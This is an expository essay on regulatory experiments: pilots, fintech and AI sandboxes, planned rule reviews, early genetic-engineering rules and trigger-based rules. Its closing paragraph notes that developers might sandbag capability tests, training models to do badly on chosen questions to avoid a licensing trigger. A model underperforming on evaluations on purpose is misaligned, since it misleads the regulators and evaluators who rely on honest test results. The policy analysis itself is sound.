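*Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) gives the example of a government that lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h on certain motorways at weekends, then compares traffic and air quality there with those on roads where the usual limit applies. Before starting, the government should decide what it is testing, which measurements will count, who will evaluate them, and which results would justify ending or extending the experiment. Otherwise supporters can wait for the results and pick whichever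 measurement looks best.

The comparison group matters because other things change during a trial. Suppose a state chooses half its large employers by lot and makes them audit their AI hiring software. Complaints of discrimination at those employers fall from 10 to 7 per 1,000 applicants. At the other employers, which did no audits, complaints fall from 10 to 8. The effect of the audits is:

(10 − 7) − (10 − 8) = 1

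Without the second group, the state would have concluded that the audits were three times as effective as they really were. If employers had volunteered instead, the comparison would have been less reliable, because the volunteers might already have been more careful.

Most regulators do nothing like this. In *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation*, Greenstone (2009) criticizes American agencies for estimating a rule's costs and benefits before it takes effect, when they know least, and rarely checking afterwards. In the 1970s, opponents of catalytic converters put the cost at up to $300 a car, but it turned out to be about $165. Carmakers also predicted that cars would use much more fuel, but the first model with a converter was 13.5% more fuel-efficient than the one before it.

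Greenstone wants agencies to start new rules on a small scale, with random assignment where possible. An independent board would review the evidence by a fixed date. It could repeal a rule that failed, and a rule that passed would automatically extend to everyone it was meant for. The board's decision would stand unless Congress and the president overruled it. If the board missed its deadline, the rule would lapse. Like a sunset clause, the proposal changes the reversion point, but the outcome depends on evidence as well as votes. It also shares a weakness of sunset clauses, since a good rule could lapse because the board was late.

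An essay in Lawfare argues that experiments lower the political stakes, because both sides take extreme positions and refuse to compromise when they expect a technology law to last a lifetime.

Rules for the most powerful AI models are hard to test in this way because too few companies train such models to form two comparable groups. Rules meant to prevent rare disasters are even harder to test. If a system produces no disaster in *n* independent uses, we can be about 95% confident only that the chance per use is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 safe uses, the chance could still be nearly 1 in 1,000, far too high for a disaster that would kill thousands of people. Trials are better suited to rules for employers, schools and clinics, because these institutions are numerous and the harms are common enough to count.

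### How pilots fail

In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on law, reviewed two decades of French experiments and found that most had serious flaws. Some had contradictory aims or badly chosen participants. Authorities sometimes extended a measure to the whole country before anyone had evaluated it, or used an experiment to support a decision they had already made.

Ranchordás describes two Dutch experiments. In 2012 the Netherlands let dentists set their own prices, but it did so everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group. Political pressure then ended the experiment early. The other experiment gave doctoral students scholarships instead of employment contracts. Only the University of Groningen was interested, so the results were weak evidence about other universities, and its students complained of unequal treatment.

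A pilot can also become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that organised groups form around an experiment faster than evidence arrives. Its example is a US scheme for sharing radio frequencies. Those who benefit from an experiment keep calling it experimental because the label helps them prevent it from being ended, while critics use the same label to demand changes. Coate and Morris's model would predict that pilots persist in this way wherever participants have spent money to take part.

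The earlier illustration shows what a badly run pilot can cost. In the case considered here, there is a 20% chance that the harm is real, the damage would be $4 billion a year, the rule costs $1 billion a year, and the chance of later adopting a necessary rule (*a*) is 0.6. Suppose the government tries the rule on a tenth of the market for the first year. If the harm is not real, there is still an 80% chance that the pilot continues for another ten years.

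| | Loss if the harm is real, times 0.2 | Loss if it is not, times 0.8 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $4 billion | 0 | $4 billion |
| Pilot that raises *a* to 0.8 | $2.32 billion | $0.72 billion | $3.04 billion |
| Pilot that teaches nothing | $3.92 billion | $0.72 billion | $4.64 billion |

With these invented numbers, a pilot is better than waiting if people learn from it and worse if they don't.

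Some pilots have been useful, often on everyday subjects. In New South Wales, the environmental regulator worked with 16 local councils to test four ways to stop smokers from dropping cigarette butts. All four reduced littering, and The Policymaker's *Driving regulatory reform* reports that giving smokers a clean area of their own worked best. The state used the results in its guidelines.

### Inside a regulatory sandbox

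A regulatory sandbox lets chosen firms test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one in 2015, for companies offering new financial technology. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked.

To apply, a firm had to show that its product was a genuine innovation and would benefit British consumers, that it needed the regulator's help, and that it had a plan for testing. The regulator admitted a group of about 25 firms about every six months and gave each one a case officer, who helped design the test and explained the rules. The firm then received a restricted authorisation, sold its product to a limited number of customers and reported regularly. After six months it submitted a final report and left. Many firms then applied for full authorisation.

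A sandbox is a looser kind of experiment than the speed limit trial. The regulator learns about individual products, but a few dozen hand-picked start-ups can't show how a rule affects a whole industry. Some sandboxes suspend no rules and only offer advice.

Cornelli and colleagues studied the 118 firms in the first five groups. Joining the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, or $700,000, and made it 50% more likely to raise any. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also found that the firms were more likely to survive and obtain patents.

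The regulator chose promising firms, which might have raised more money anyway. To address this, Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had already joined with firms that the regulator would admit later, so both groups were good enough to get in. They also matched sandbox firms with outside firms of similar age, industry and location whose chief executives were of the same sex. Both methods gave an effect of about 15%. The first is more convincing because matching cannot capture the quality of an idea or a management team, which the regulator was judging. But it may still be biased, because firms may have applied just when they were ready to seek investment.

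Admission seems to have helped firms partly by reassuring investors. The effect was strongest in the first six months and for small, young firms that outsiders found hard to judge. It was weaker where the chief executive had a background in financial law and so needed less guidance. If investors treat admission as a stamp of approval, some of the money may have come at the expense of equally good firms outside the sandbox. France's financial regulator has made a similar complaint about fairness. But Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence of benefits beyond the participants.

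Neither result shows that consumers were better off, and Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to measure that. Funding is a reasonable measure of whether a sandbox helps start-ups, but a government that wants to know whether a safety rule is necessary would have to measure accidents or complaints.

### Sandboxes for AI

The EU's AI Act, Utah's AI law and a US Senate bill all use the word "sandbox" or the idea behind it, but they offer companies different things.

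| | EU AI Act | Utah | Proposed US SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company gets | Guidance, and protection from fines under the Act | An agreement that softens or suspends particular state rules | A waiver of federal regulations |
| How long it lasts | Set for each project | One year, renewable once | Two years, renewable four times |
| Who decides | A national authority | The state's AI office, with other agencies | The agency concerned, with appeal to the White House |

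The AI Act required every member state to have at least one sandbox by August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved that deadline to August 2027. In a sandbox, a company agrees a testing plan with the authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the Act, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end it receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin in December 2027, four months after the new deadline, so companies in countries that wait until the deadline will have little time to learn from a sandbox.

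Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Its first agreement was with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The office also studied such chatbots more widely, and in 2025 the legislature drew partly on that work to pass a new law rather than a permanent exemption. The law requires companies to tell users that a mental health chatbot is not human and bars them from selling users' health information.

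A riskier pilot began in January 2026, when Utah let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Those checks can show how often doctors agree with the system. To learn whether patients do better or worse, the state would also have to follow similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

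Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies ask federal agencies to waive regulations that hinder an AI product, as Kraus (2026) explains in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*. An agency would have 90 days to decide, with a possible 30-day extension, according to Digital Policy Alert. If it refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose decision would be final. That office could also propose faster procedures for waiving a particular regulation and, if the agency objected, rule on its own appeal. Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and the programme would end after twelve years.

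The bill would also make old regulations easier to remove. Each year the White House office would recommend regulations for Congress to repeal or amend, and Congress could do so by simple majority. Companies would still be subject to federal statutes and state laws, and could still face private lawsuits.

There is a sensible case for sandboxes because existing rules can be hard to apply to AI. Some transport regulations assume a human driver, and lenders must explain why they refuse credit, which is difficult with some AI models. Cato Institute's *AI sandbox* credits a monitored testing programme in California with helping to make driverless cars possible. The state could also withdraw permission, and in October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

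The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation. The bill's wording partly supports this criticism. The Revolving Door Project points out that the bill covers nearly every kind of federal regulation, including workplace safety and water quality standards, with no apparent limit on how many a company could ask to waive. The Writers Guild of America West objects that applicants would lead the assessment of their own risks, and that ten years is far longer than any pilot needs. After ten years, a company could have built its business around the waiver, and it would fight to keep it. Kraus adds that outdated regulations often need rewriting for AI, which the bill allows but does nothing to encourage.

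As of mid-2026, the SANDBOX Act had no cosponsors and had not moved since its introduction, according to AIP's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*. It will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it. A cryptocurrency bill also included a sandbox proposal, "AI Innovation Labs" for financial companies, which 78 organisations asked the Senate to remove in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

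### Programmes that plan to learn

Agencies revise their rules quite often, but usually because someone complains or something goes wrong. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that had committed in advance to reviewing a rule and had arranged to gather new evidence for the review. They examined 32 reported initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found five that qualified.

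More than half the initiatives dropped out because nothing showed that agencies had implemented them or made substantial changes. Six were promises to review rules every few years, and nobody could confirm that agencies had kept them. Other agencies collected evidence or changed rules, but not both. The road safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its standards had worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the studies to adjust a standard.

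The five successes were national air quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Air quality is the fullest example. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency has had to review each standard every five years. Its scientists summarise the research and outside experts check the summary before officials consider changing the limit. Congress also paid for research timed to inform the reviews of soot and other fine particles. As evidence showed smaller particles did more harm, the agency moved from measuring all airborne dust to measuring particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5. The agency has often missed the five-year deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits.

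In all five programmes, one group assessed the evidence and another decided what to do about it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after a dispute over cargo doors that had failed in flight. Regulators and companies have since carried out more than 80% of its recommendations.

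McCray and colleagues note that the impetus for planned revision usually came from outside the agency. Officials have reasons to dislike it. Reviews use up small budgets, changing their minds looks weak, and companies, which often prefer a poor rule to an unpredictable one, may resist a rule that could soon disappear. Public-interest groups may fear having to fight the same battle repeatedly with less money. But a scheduled review gives researchers a reason to study whether a rule works, and they have little reason to do so if everyone treats the rule as final.

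### Two early rules for genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species, producing what is known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that modified bacteria would escape and spread disease. After a voluntary pause and a conference at Asilomar, California, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments, including any release of modified organisms into the environment, and required others to be done in specially sealed laboratories. Scientists who broke them could lose federal funding. Private companies could choose whether to comply.

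In 1977 specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. Government researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria as a worst-case test and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978, 1980 and 1982, after which most experiments needed few special precautions.

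The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms, which replaced a 1990 law, requires a safety assessment and official approval before anyone grows or sells a modified crop. By 2010 the European Commission had funded more than 130 research projects involving over 500 research groups, and it concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than ordinary plant breeding, but the basic law stayed the same. Only one modified crop, a maize first approved in 1998, is grown commercially in the EU.

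The directive exempts older methods that change plants at random with radiation or chemicals. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that newer techniques such as gene editing were not exempt, even though they can make smaller and more precise changes. The Commission proposed a reform in 2023, and in December 2025 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text that would treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones. But the new rules apply only two years after they enter into force, so in December 2026 the 2001 system still covers gene-edited crops.

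Part of the difference is legal. The NIH's director could amend the guidelines after taking advice and public comments. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so no statute prevented this. In the EU, the Commission can update some technical annexes, but changing which techniques are exempt takes a new law.

Public opinion probably mattered more. Approving a crop under the directive needs no new law, yet European governments regularly failed to agree on approvals. Many Europeans distrusted food regulators after the outbreak of mad cow disease in the 1990s and saw little benefit for themselves in modified crops. In 2015 the EU amended the directive to let countries ban crops that the EU had approved, and most member states used the new power. The rules on growing modified crops were therefore not locked in, since they changed in the direction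 voters wanted. The directive's treatment of gene editing is a better candidate, since the 2001 drafters could not have considered it and many governments had wanted a change for years.

The risks also differed, because American scientists could test their fears inside a laboratory, while a crop in a field can spread its genes to other plants, which makes mistakes harder to correct. The researchers who wanted looser American rules also advised the NIH, which paid for the research. That made revision quick, but it would have been dangerous if the early fears had been right.

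A local rule from the same period lasted much longer. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed its own ordinance on recombinant DNA. Laboratories there still need a city permit, yet Cambridge has become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

### Rules with a trigger

A legislature can also decide in advance what will happen if a measurement reaches a certain level or a particular event occurs. Switzerland did this with its carbon levy on heating fuels. The law set emissions targets and raised the levy automatically if the country missed them, so the levy went from 12 francs a tonne in 2008 to 120 in 2022. In June 2021 Swiss voters rejected a new climate law. The levy still rose the following January because the country had missed an earlier target, and opponents would have needed a new law to stop the increase.

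The conditional AI rule that Winter and Bullock suggest would work in the same way. For example, a law could require a licence only once a model passes a test of its ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The law would have to specify the test, who runs it, and the score that triggers the requirement. It should also specify what evidence would lift the requirement, because otherwise the rule could impose it but not remove it.

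The test will make mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have the dangerous ability, and the test detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, and miss five dangerous ones. Raising the score needed to flag a model would wrongly flag fewer safe models but miss more dangerous ones. A second, more expensive test for flagged models would reduce false alarms, but it could not catch the five that the first test missed.

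Companies would also have reason to avoid setting off the trigger. A developer that runs its own tests might try less hard to draw out a model's abilities, or train it to do badly on the chosen questions. An independent tester could change the questions regularly. A trigger based on harm that has already happened, such as a serious cyberattack, would be harder to manipulate, but it might come too late for a model that people can download and copy.
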